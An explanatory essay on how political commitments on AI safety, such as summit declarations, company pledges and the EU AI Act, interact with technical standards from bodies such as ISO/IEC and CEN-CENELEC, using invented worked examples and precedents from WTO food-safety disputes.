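# How International Political Commitments and Technical Standards Interact in AI Safety

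## Who makes political commitments on AI safety, and who writes the technical standards

Heads of government, ministers and company executives make political commitments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). These are promises about how they will build or supervise AI, made in a treaty, declaration, summit statement or accord. Engineers, auditors and other specialists write technical standards, which are documented, agreed rules for how to make, manage, measure or test something. A commitment to "safe" AI doesn't specify what a developer has to do day to day. A standard can supply that detail, but nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it.

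Most of the safety commitments concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The dangers governments name most often are misuse, such as for cyberattacks or making biological weapons, and loss of human control over the systems.

### What a promise binds, and whom

A summit declaration is the least binding kind of commitment. Governments endorse a text at the end of a meeting, but no parliament ratifies it and no court can enforce it, so a government that ignores it risks little beyond embarrassment. The wording tends to be weak as well. Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) reproduces the text of the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Its endorsers, including the United States and China, "take note" of a charter on access to AI and "recognize" a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks.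 Both are labelled "voluntary and non-binding". The passage on secure and trusted AI does not commit the endorsers to test any model.

Some states decline to sign even softly worded statements. A year earlier in Paris, 61 states signed a statement in favour of open, ethical and safe AI, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The summits are continuing, and Switzerland will host the next one back to back with a United Nations technology meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

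| Date | Summit | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | A declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety pledges by leading AI companies |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits |
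| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Priorities so far: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use |

A company pledge is more direct than a declaration by governments because it comes from the firm that builds the model. It binds only the firms that sign, and more by reputation than by law, although a firm that publicly claims to keep a pledge while breaking it may violate rules against deceiving customers or investors. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

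Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Such a treaty normally applies to companies only after a state has turned it into domestic rules.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding on every provider that puts a "high-risk" AI system into service in the EU, wherever the provider has its headquarters. Yet lawmakers left much of the detail to standards bodies. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, June 2026) lists the usual reasons for handing over this work. Standard-setters have expertise that legislators lack, and they can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. Politicians may also be glad to have sensitive questions settled out of public view. That last reason suggests that the work is less technical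 than it looks, since a committee has to decide what counts as discrimination, or as safe, before anyone can measure it.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are associations of national standards bodies. In some countries the national body is a government agency, in others a private association. The two organisations run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42 for short, in which each participating country has one vote. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in their joint Directives:

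1. A national body, another committee or one of a few other authorised parties proposes a standard. The committee's active members (the countries that have accepted a duty to vote) decide by ballot, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must also name experts to do the work.
2. A working group writes the draft by consensus. National bodies appoint most of the experts, but each expert sits in a personal capacity and represents no country.
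3. The whole committee comments on the draft for eight to 16 weeks, and somebody has to respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether consensus exists, which means that no important interest sustains its opposition on a substantial issue. Opponents have a right to a hearing and no veto. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote on the resulting "enquiry draft" for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the active members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
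5. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee does make technical changes, the national bodies normally vote again.

A draft can meet one of the two conditions in the fourth step and still fail the other. If 30 active members vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the ten against exceed the limit of one quarter of all votes, so the draft fails. It needs 23 in favour, which means eight countries can block it. If ten national bodies from outside the committee also vote yes, the same ten opponents make up exactly a quarter of the 40 votes and the draft passes. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes submitted without technical comments. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian national body, explains that Norway mostly abstains when it has no national interest,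 expertise or consensus on a subject. Countries that care about a draft therefore have more influence over the result than the membership list would suggest.

An older ISO planning sheet lists a two-year track and a default three-year track for committees. Under the 2026 Directives, ISO and IEC cancel any project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, though a project can get one extension of up to 12 months. Optional preliminary work can take another 24 months before the 36 months begin. The ballots and comment period normally take only about 32 weeks. Most of the remaining time is spent drafting and working through objections.

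The stricter deadlines may have drawbacks. In July 2026, three months before they were due to take effect, a long-standing member of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security wrote in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* that he expected some standards to be less polished. He also thought that a national body that disliked a project would have more chance to block it by prolonging debate on side issues until time ran out. He describes his view as somewhat jaundiced, and the rules are too new to know if he is right.

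The political calendar moves faster than standards development. If a committee had registered a project with a 36-month limit on the day the Bletchley summit opened, the project would reach that limit in November 2026, three summits later.

The experts who write the standards come from companies, consultancies, universities and public agencies. Non-profit organisations can apply for liaison status, which lets them comment or join a working group but not vote. Companies cannot become liaisons, so they send people through their national bodies. National bodies' dues pay for most of the work of the Geneva offices, but the experts' employers usually pay for their travel and time. Although countries have equal votes, a large firm can afford to send several people to every meeting for three years, while a small charity often cannot afford to send one.

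ISO and IEC are not the only bodies that write AI standards. The UK's AI Standards Hub describes six broad stages that all standards bodies share, starting with a proposal and a drafting group, but their membership differs a good deal. Hennessy and Mügge note that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has worked on AI standards for longer than the European bodies or ISO and IEC, and that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a higher output.

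| Body | What it is, and its part in AI |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Joint international subcommittee on AI; countries vote; covers vocabulary, management, testing and more |
| ITU | United Nations agency; governments and companies are members; strongest on telecommunications and multimedia |
| IEEE | Professional association of engineers; has a series of standards on ethics in system design |
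| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Joint committee of two European standards bodies; writes standards to support the AI Act |
| ETSI | European telecommunications standards body; companies join directly; works on the security of AI |
| NIST | United States government agency; publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk and contributes to other bodies' standards |

By July 2025 these and other organisations had produced more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU, who spoke at the launch of a shared database (transcript in Digital Watch, *High-level AI Standards panel*, 2025).

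### Four kinds of standard

The figure of 700 reveals little about safety, because standards do very different jobs.

ISO/IEC 22989, a terminology standard published in 2022, defines the basic vocabulary of AI so that a regulator in one country and a developer in another can tell whether they disagree or are only using terms differently.

A measurement standard describes how to obtain a number. ISO/IEC TS 4213, also from 2022, describes ways to measure how well a machine-learning system sorts items into classes. It explains how to calculate an error rate properly but does not specify how low that rate should be. "TS" stands for Technical Specification, an intermediate document that a committee can publish when it has not yet reached full agreement.

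A management-system standard prescribes how an organisation runs a process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for AI. It requires organisations that adopt it to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes. Two companies can comply fully and still sell products of very different quality.

A performance standard states the result that the product itself must achieve. Most AI examples cover narrow applications. ISO 22737, from 2021, for example, contains performance requirements and test procedures for low-speed automated vehicles on predefined routes. An equivalent for a frontier model might cap the share of attempts in which the model gives working help with a cyberattack. Neither ISO/IEC 22989 nor ISO/IEC 42001 contains such a limit.

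These four kinds probably become outdated at different speeds. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, made a common complaint when he told the 2025 panel that the typical standards cycle was "not fit for purpose" for AI. He has a strong case for test questions that next year's model may answer perfectly, but a definition of "training data" or a duty to keep test records can go through a three-year procedure without much harm.

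### One promise, from the podium to the audit

Suppose a government and a developer both declare that the developer will "test the model before release". This leaves much undefined, including whether a small update counts as a new model and whether use by the developer's own staff counts as release. A terminology standard can settle some of these questions if the parties agree to use its definitions.

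The developer then needs a procedure. If it adopts ISO/IEC 42001, it can draw on the controls listed in the standard's annex. One of these has the developer define and document how it verifies and validates an AI system, using criteria it sets itself. The promise has now become a recurring task with a responsible person and a file of records, but a very weak test could still satisfy it.

The results therefore depend heavily on the test method. Someone has to choose the tasks, the tools available to the model, whether its safeguards are on or off, how many attempts it gets, and who grades the answers. The number of attempts alone can change the reported result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one attempt out of ten, a tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Both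 testers have kept the promise honestly, but a minister comparing their reports would think they had tested different models. A shared measurement standard would at least make the figures comparable. Deciding which figure is too high for release would still require a performance standard or a ruling by someone with authority.

The last step is conformity assessment, which means testing, auditing or certification to show whether an organization meets a standard. A developer can assess itself and publish a declaration, a customer can assess it as a condition of buying, or an independent body can assess it and issue a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. ISO does not certify anyone, but ISO and IEC write standards for the bodies that assess conformity. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers those that audit and certify AI management systems.

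A certificate's value depends on the kind of standard behind it. An auditor who certifies a developer against ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the management system, including any testing procedure, meets the requirements and whether staff follow it, but does not establish that the model is safe. A laboratory that tests a product against a performance standard does make a claim about the product, but it needs a previously agreed pass mark to do so.

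Politicians and executives create the duty to test AI systems, but they rely on standards committees to define the tests. The committees can specify a good test in great detail but have no power to make a developer run it. Political commitments and technical standards could therefore make each other more useful. They could also get in each other's way. A government might point to a certificate instead of keeping its promise, or a committee might stall because its members are waiting for politicians to decide.

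## What it means for two kinds of rule to complement, replace or crowd out each other

Saying that political commitments and technical standards "reinforce each other" can mean either that they do more for safety together than they would separately, or that having one makes it easier to get the other. A standard can work very well alongside a commitment and still make governments less likely to adopt that commitment. Someone who confuses the two meanings may therefore recommend a standard that leaves people less safe.

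### What the two achieve together

Take some measure of safety and call it S. It could be the share of frontier developers that test their models adequately before release. Let c be 1 if there is a political commitment to test and 0 if there isn't, and let t be 1 or 0 in the same way for a technical standard on how to test. S(c,t) then has four values, one for each combination. The two instruments are complements if

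S(1,1) − S(1,0) − S(0,1) + S(0,0) > 0

and substitutes if the left-hand side is below zero. Grouping the terms as [S(1,1) − S(1,0)] − [S(0,1) − S(0,0)] makes this easier to read. The first bracket is what the standard adds when a commitment exists, and the second is what it adds when there is none.

Here is an example with invented numbers for the share of developers that test adequately:

| | No standard | Standard |
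|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 10% | 15% |
| Commitment | 50% | 60% |

The standard adds ten percentage points when a commitment is in place but only five when there is none, perhaps because a developer then has little reason to pay for a demanding test that its rivals skip. The difference is +5, so the two are complements. The difference is also +5 for the commitment, which adds 45 points where a standard exists and 40 where it doesn't.

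Substitutes can still be worth having together. If the bottom-right figure were 52%, the sum would be −3, yet a country with both instruments would do slightly better than a country with only one. One instrument fully replaces the other only if adding the second changes nothing. If the figure were 45%, a country with both would do worse than a country with the commitment alone. This could happen if developers used an undemanding standard as an excuse to drop better tests.

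The sign of the interaction can also depend on how the effects are measured. Measured as ratios, the same invented figures make the two instruments substitutes. The commitment alone multiplies the share by 5 and the standard alone multiplies it by 1.5, so together they would raise it to 75% if the effects simply multiplied, but the table shows only 60%. Percentage points are the better measure if each careless developer adds about the same amount of risk. If a single careless developer is enough for a disaster, the better measure is the chance that all developers test adequately. With two developers who decide independently, that chance is 1% with neither instrument, 25% with the commitment, 2.25% with the standard and 36% with both. The interaction is then +9.75 points, so the two are stronger complements than they first appeared.

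### How one changes the chance of getting the other

A standard can also come first, before governments decide whether to make a commitment. It crowds out the commitment if it lowers the chance of one, or of a strong one, and crowds it in if it raises that chance. Ministers might cite the standard as proof that they needn't act, but a promise to test is easier to make when everybody already knows what the test is.

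Say (again with invented numbers) that the chance of a commitment is 40% without the standard and 10% with it. Without the standard, the expected share of developers that test adequately is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.

With the standard it is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15% = 19.5%.

The standard lowers expected safety by 6.5 points, even though it complements the commitment and helps whether or not a commitment exists. It adds 5 points on its own and another 5 in the 10% of cases where governments also make the commitment, which adds 0.5 on average. But it also lowers the chance of a commitment by 30 percentage points, and because the commitment is worth 40 points, this reduces expected safety by 12 points.

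The break-even chance p solves 60p + 15(1 − p) = 26, which gives p = 11/45, or about 24%. A standard that cuts the chance of a commitment from 40% to 30% is still worth having, but one that cuts it to 20% is not. The result depends heavily on how much weaker the standard is than the commitment. If the standard alone brought the share to 26% or more, crowding out could not make it a bad idea.

A standard can also make a commitment more likely even when the two are substitutes, as they are in the version with 52% in the bottom-right corner. If the standard raises the chance of a commitment from 40% to 60% in that version, the expected share is 0.6 × 52% + 0.4 × 15% = 37.2%, well above 26%.

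The most common form of crowding out may be that ministers still sign a commitment but promise less, which an analysis misses if it treats commitments as simply present or absent. Suppose the chance of a signature stays at 40%, but the text is now so weak that only 25% of developers test adequately with both instruments in place. The expected share is then 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 15% = 19%, slightly worse than when the commitment nearly disappeared. A researcher who only counted signatures would miss this crowding out, while one who only looked at outcomes might wrongly conclude that a standard and a full-strength commitment are substitutes.

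### Hard law, soft law and overlapping regimes

Most of the relevant scholarship is about a related pair, hard law and soft law. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) uses a definition that the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal helped develop in 2000. A rule is harder if it binds the parties (obligation), states exactly what they must do (precision) and gives a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply it (delegation). Weakness on any of the three makes it softer.

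By this definition most AI pledges and standards are soft, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) groups standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles together as such. But the New Delhi Declaration is weak on all three counts, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is weak mainly on obligation, since it is fairly precise about process and independent auditors can judge whether a company meets it. A commitment could therefore supply the obligation and a standard the precision, which is a good reason to expect the two to complement each other. This only works if the commitment carries some obligation, however, and the New Delhi Declaration carries very little.

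Abbott and Snidal also explained that governments choose soft instruments because they are easier to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room to learn. Sometimes these instruments are a step towards harder law, but often governments prefer them as they are. In later work summarised by Shaffer and Pollack, Abbott and Snidal described three routes to deeper cooperation. A vague framework treaty can gain detail over time, an agreement among a few states can gain members, and a non-binding text can lead to a binding one.

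Other scholars disagree about the value of the soft stage. Legal positivists, who regard binding force as the mark of law, tend to see soft law as second best. Constructivists, who think states can change their view of their own interests by talking to each other, see soft law as a means of persuasion. Faced with hundreds of AI standards and few binding rules, a positivist would probably see an incomplete body of law, while a constructivist might see governments learning what they want.

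When these writers call hard and soft law complements, they usually mean either that a soft text prepares the way for a hard one or that it fills in a hard one's details. Only filling in details concerns the joint effect of the two texts. Preparing the way is crowding in, and evidence for either claim does not support the other.

Shaffer and Pollack add a third relation, antagonism, in which governments or private groups promote one instrument to undermine another. They describe antagonism as something people do with instruments, because a legal text has no aims. In their account, the likelihood of antagonism depends on two conditions.

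The first is conflict over who gains and who bears the burden. Much of the legal literature treats cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would benefit from the same deal but each party is tempted to cheat. Shaffer and Pollack object that this ignores disagreement about which deal to make. In AI, the type of problem affects what a standard can do by itself. If developers only need a common meaning for "training data", almost any definition will work and publishing one may be enough. If each developer saves money by skipping a test, a published test method changes little until someone enforces a commitment to use it. And if two countries each prefer the test that suits their own companies, they will fight over the standard before anyone can enforce it. Abbott (2000), in *International “Standards” and International Governance*, similarly argues that different standard-setting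 problems lead to different mixes of private and state governance.

The second condition is that governments can choose between forums. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) gave the name "regime complex" to a set of institutions that partly overlap on one issue and have no agreed ranking among them. It studied the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and crop genes, to which five separate international regimes applied, including ones for trade, farming and biodiversity. Raustiala and Victor expected that in such an arrangement existing rules would limit what negotiators could put in new ones, governments would take issues to whichever forum suited them, and the rules would contradict each other. They also expected that negotiators would often use broad wording to avoid resolving the contradictions, leaving officials to resolve them when they put the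 rules into practice.

A formula with one commitment and one standard is therefore a simplification. Five instruments make ten pairs, and the same standard could strengthen one commitment while undercutting another. AI has far more than five instruments, and Faveri and colleagues point to datasets of over 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and over 200 American state and federal laws and regulations. They also describe the dilemma this creates for anyone drafting a new rule. Copying an existing rule keeps things simple but entrenches its flaws, while writing a different one may improve on it but adds to the confusion.

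Shaffer and Pollack combine the two conditions as follows:

| | Little conflict over gains and costs | Sharp conflict over gains and costs |
|---|---|---|
| One isolated regime | Hard and soft law complement each other | Antagonism possible, but fixed members and rules leave few openings for it |
| Several overlapping regimes | Complements possible, with some trouble in coordinating | Antagonism likely |

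Their main example is genetically modified food. The United States favoured the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreement on food safety requires countries to base import restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. The European Union, which wanted more room for precaution, promoted a separate biosafety protocol under the biodiversity convention. The Americans asked for a clause to protect their rights under trade law. They got a sentence in the preamble stating that the protocol does not change existing obligations, but the next sentence states that it is not subordinate to other agreements. An EU representative observed that the two cancel each other out. When the United States brought a WTO case against the European rules in 2003, the EU cited the protocol in its defence.

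In later work on nuclear weapons and humanitarian intervention, Shaffer and Pollack (2011) again found states and other groups using soft law to weaken long-standing hard law. They concluded that this had made some of the most basic international rules less clear.

AI already meets the condition of overlapping regimes. The amount of conflict probably varies with the kind of standard. Antagonism is more likely over performance standards than over a shared vocabulary, because countries have more to lose from a requirement that one country's models meet and another's don't.

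*Transnational Business Governance Interactions* (Eberlein, Abbott and colleagues, 2014) takes a finer-grained approach to schemes that regulate business across borders, dividing the regulatory process into parts and identifying where schemes can interact. It also distinguishes a scheme's capacity and performance from its eventual social and environmental impact. This is useful for AI because a single label can hide opposite effects. A summit might help a standards committee by drawing attention and money to it (scholars call deliberate steering of this kind orchestration) and later make agreement harder by attracting delegates who care mostly about trade. *The Interactive Dynamics of Transnational Business Governance* (Wood, Abbott and colleagues, 2015) described most legal theorists' accounts of such interactions as "tentative, incomplete and unsystematic". None of these frameworks predicts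 how large an effect will be, and in the worked example the sizes of the effects determined whether the total was positive or negative.

### What would show crowding out

Shaffer and Pollack borrow from Raustiala a distinction between compliance, which means only that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. A developer that has always tested its models complies with a testing pledge on the day it signs, but the pledge did not cause the testing. Claims about crowding out also need evidence of cause, because finding a standard but no commitment does little to show that the standard displaced the commitment.

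To tell whether a technical standard complements, replaces or crowds out political commitments, researchers need most of all to estimate what governments would have done without the standard. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can compare similar countries or issues with and without a standard. The history of forest certification allows such comparisons, and survey experiments create them artificially.

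The next check is the order of events, and publication dates are a bad guide to it. A committee that publishes a standard a month after a summit has usually been working on it for two or three years. Ministers may hold back from a commitment long before a standard appears because they expect one. The relevant date is when the people deciding on the commitment first had reason to count on a standard.

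Commitments and standards may also appear together because they share a cause, such as a scandal that prompts both. Suppose that half of all years contain a scandal, and that in those years a summit commitment and a new standard each have a 60% chance. In other years each has a 10% chance, and neither affects the other. Commitments will then appear in about 53% of the years with a new standard and 25% of the years without one. This would look like crowding in, and could hide a real crowding-out effect of moderate size. A common cause can also create the false appearance of crowding out. An industry that dislikes regulation may write a voluntary standard and separately lobby against a treaty. Unless the standard helped the lobbying succeed, the treaty would have failed anyway.

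These checks can be applied to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body that sets food standards, where a commitment affected the standards. Codex standards were voluntary, and food specialists dominated the meetings. Since 1995, a country that follows them has been presumed to comply with the WTO's food-safety agreement. The agreement and the standards became complements in at least one sense, because a Codex standard now carried more legal weight. But Shaffer and Pollack argue that the same link made new standards harder to agree on. The American and European delegations bargained to a deadlock over genetically modified food.

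The timing is consistent with the WTO link having drawn trade officials into Codex. An empirical study they cite, by Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen, counted ten delegates from foreign, trade, finance and similar ministries at one Codex committee in 1992, 32 in 2000 and 41 in 2001. A European official also described a motive, explaining that the EU used to be able to ignore Codex standards it disliked and no longer could. A common cause is harder to rule out, because the transatlantic dispute over genetically modified crops might have brought trade officials to those meetings even without the WTO link. Comparing Codex committees that handled contested subjects with committees that handled uncontested ones would help separate the two explanations. As it stands, the case is decent evidence that a binding agreement can crowd out new standards, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is.

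It also suggests that the two separate questions are connected. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that when a deal will last and can be enforced, the parties have more reason to hold out for the version they prefer. They likewise have more reason to fight over a standard that becomes more powerful when paired with a commitment. Rules that strongly complement each other may therefore be unusually hard to adopt together.

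### A standard written because the treaty failed

Some standards exist only because governments tried and failed to negotiate a treaty. John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, found strong support for the view that soft law is a second-best option that people create when, and because, talks between governments have failed.

People would ordinarily call such a standard a substitute for the treaty, but whether it is one under the formula depends on S(1,1), the outcome with both, which nobody observes in this case. With the invented numbers from earlier, and a treaty as the commitment, the standard raises the share of developers that test adequately from 10% to 15% after the talks collapse. The treaty alone would have raised it to 50%, so the standard is a poor replacement. It is also a complement, because it would add ten points if the treaty were revived, compared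 with the five it adds without one.

The standard doesn't seem to have crowded out the treaty either, because the treaty failed first. A survey of many issues would find standards mostly where there were no treaties, and could easily conclude that the standards had crowded out treaties, when the failure of treaties had led to the standards.

An existing standard could still make governments less willing to return to a failed negotiation. If the chance of reviving the treaty was below 12.5% before the standard, the standard is worth having even if it reduces that chance to zero, because a 12.5% chance of gaining 40 points is worth exactly the 5 points that the standard adds on its own. If the chance was 40%, the break-even figure of 24% applies again. Whether the standard is worth having therefore depends on how likely the treaty was to be revived, and a government that never wanted the treaty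 has an incentive to understate that likelihood.

The prospect of a voluntary standard may crowd out a treaty before anyone has drafted the standard, because negotiators who know they can fall back on one have less to lose by walking out of treaty talks. A standard that seems to have followed the failure of the talks may therefore have helped cause it. To find out, a researcher would have to read the records of the talks and see whether delegations were already discussing the standard while they were still bargaining.

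## How law and treaties give technical standards force

A technical standard gains legal force when a law, treaty or contract refers to it, an arrangement known as legal reference. Legislators or treaty negotiators state an aim, such as safe food, and a technical body works out the details. The legal text then attaches consequences to the resulting standard, and these vary widely in strength.

| Consequence | If you follow the standard | If you depart from it | Example |
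|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | You comply | You break the law | A building code that names a wiring standard |
| Presumption of conformity | You count as compliant until an authority proves otherwise | You must show compliance another way | Harmonised standards in the EU |
| Benchmark in trade disputes | Your country's rule counts as lawful | Your country may have to justify its rule | Food standards in the WTO |
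| Contract term | You keep the contract | You may lose the customer | A buyer who demands an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |

Drafters who refer to a technical standard in a law must also choose whether to cite one edition or the standard in general. If they cite one edition, the legal duty stays the same until legislators change it, even if the test in that edition has become useless. If they cite the standard in general, the standards committee can change what the law requires by publishing a new edition, without a vote in parliament. This choice is harder than usual for AI because AI tests become outdated so quickly.

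Safety standards seldom spread without pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion. The 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* reported that few organisations adopt international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as a partial exception. The interviewees were not a random sample, but low adoption is unsurprising when each developer saves money by skipping a test.

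### Food safety after 1995

The Codex Alimentarius Commission had been writing food standards for three decades before the WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement on food safety gave them legal weight on 1 January 1995. The agreement requires WTO members to base their food-safety rules on Codex standards where they exist, and it presumes that countries that follow Codex are in compliance. A member may still set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment.

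The agreement binds governments and places no duty on food companies. It does not require a government to copy a Codex limit into its own law, but an exporting country that objects to a stricter limit can bring a case.

The United States and Canada challenged the European ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, five of which had Codex standards. In *EC–Hormones*, the first panel of judges held in 1997 that "based on" a standard meant the same as "conforming to" it, which would have made Codex standards close to compulsory. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this in January 1998, reasoning that governments would not have made voluntary standards binding without much clearer wording. It also held that governments had a right to choose a higher level of protection, and that the complaining country had to make its case first.

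The Europeans lost anyway, because they had no adequate risk assessment. Their studies dealt mostly with the hormones' general cancer risk, and hardly at all with residues in the meat of treated cattle. Because they kept the ban, the WTO in 1999 allowed the United States and Canada to put retaliatory tariffs on European goods worth roughly US$117 million and C$11 million a year.

*EC–Sardines* concerned a label, so it fell under a different WTO text, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). A European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for a single species found mainly around Europe. Peru canned a Pacific species, which a Codex standard let sellers call sardines if they added a qualifier such as the region of origin. The Appellate Body sided with Peru in 2002. It also rejected the European argument that only standards adopted by consensus should count, so a standard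 that barely passes a vote can have the same weight in a dispute as one that everybody supports.

### Close votes at Codex

Codex normally works by consensus, but in July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, it adopted its limits on growth hormones by a reported 33 votes to 29. The United States opened its WTO case the following January. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by a reported 69 votes to 67.

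It is unclear whether giving a technical body political force turns it into a political body. The timing is consistent with this, as is the rise in trade and foreign-ministry delegates that Shaffer and Pollack describe. But the dispute over hormones is older than the SPS Agreement. The European ban and the first American retaliation date from the 1980s, and Codex voted down the same limits in 1991. The agreement may still have influenced that vote, because negotiators were already working on it and delegates could guess how important a Codex standard might soon become.

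The two famous votes are also a biased sample. Both concerned drugs that some large meat exporters allowed and the EU banned, and people remember them because they were so close. Codex still adopts most of its standards, including many pesticide limits, without a vote. If legal force politicised everything a technical body did, these standards should have been fought over too.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that legal force makes every standard matter more, but delegates fight only where their countries' interests already conflict. This suggests that performance standards for AI will divide governments more than shared definitions will.

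Winning a close vote on a standard may also achieve less than the winners hope. The EU and China kept their bans on ractopamine after the 2012 vote, so exporters gained a legal argument against the bans but still faced different rules in different markets.

Roberts and Ziosi note that the WTO's TBT Agreement encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, and that the WTO recognises ISO, IEC and the ITU as standard-setters. A country whose AI rules differ from an ISO/IEC standard might therefore have to defend them. However, Roberts and Ziosi also point out that the agreement has a broad exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The agreement's effect on AI is also limited because it covers goods, and companies mostly sell access to frontier models as an online service.

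### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

The EU uses standards more systematically than the WTO does. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, the AI Act sets out broad requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight. Filling in the detail takes several steps, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes:

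1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover. The two bodies can refuse it.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers and counsellors.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
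4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard matches the law. An annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement.
5. If it is satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then does the standard give a presumption of conformity.

The presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof from the company to the authorities. It applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and it starts on the day the European Commission publishes the reference to the standard, as the Commission stated in a 2026 decision on standards under another EU law. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have published but the Commission hasn't cited may be technically sound, but it doesn't create the presumption.

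An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Following a standard costs a company €100,000, while using its own method of compliance costs €80,000. The company loses €200,000 if an authority successfully challenges it, and without a citation the chance of that is 30% either way. The expected cost is €160,000 with the standard and €140,000 without it, so the company uses its own method. If the standard is then cited and the presumption cuts the risk to 5% for companies that follow it, the expected cost of following it falls to €110,000. The company switches to the standard, although the standard hasn't changed and is still voluntary.

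The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten areas for standards: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC may base their standards on ISO and IEC documents, but only if these fit the definitions and aims of the AI Act.

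That condition meant JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard. The Commission's FAQ explains that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so JTC 21 had to write a new one. If another country challenged that choice at the WTO, the EU would presumably argue that the international standard was inappropriate for its aim.

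### One finished standard out of ten areas

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly late. In June 2025, the Commission replaced the request with one that had a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. A timeline shown to a working party of the Council of the European Union gives the new deadline as August 2026, which would have been more realistic. The committee did not meet either date.

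CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. On 30 September 2025 they stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later they asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passes the public enquiry can skip the final vote. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard.

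| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft in September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 | Draft in September 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry draft in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first standard written to support the Act. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026 after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Luxembourg's government quality portal, Portail Qualité, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but most of the major published ones it names are technical reports, which inform readers and set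 no requirements.

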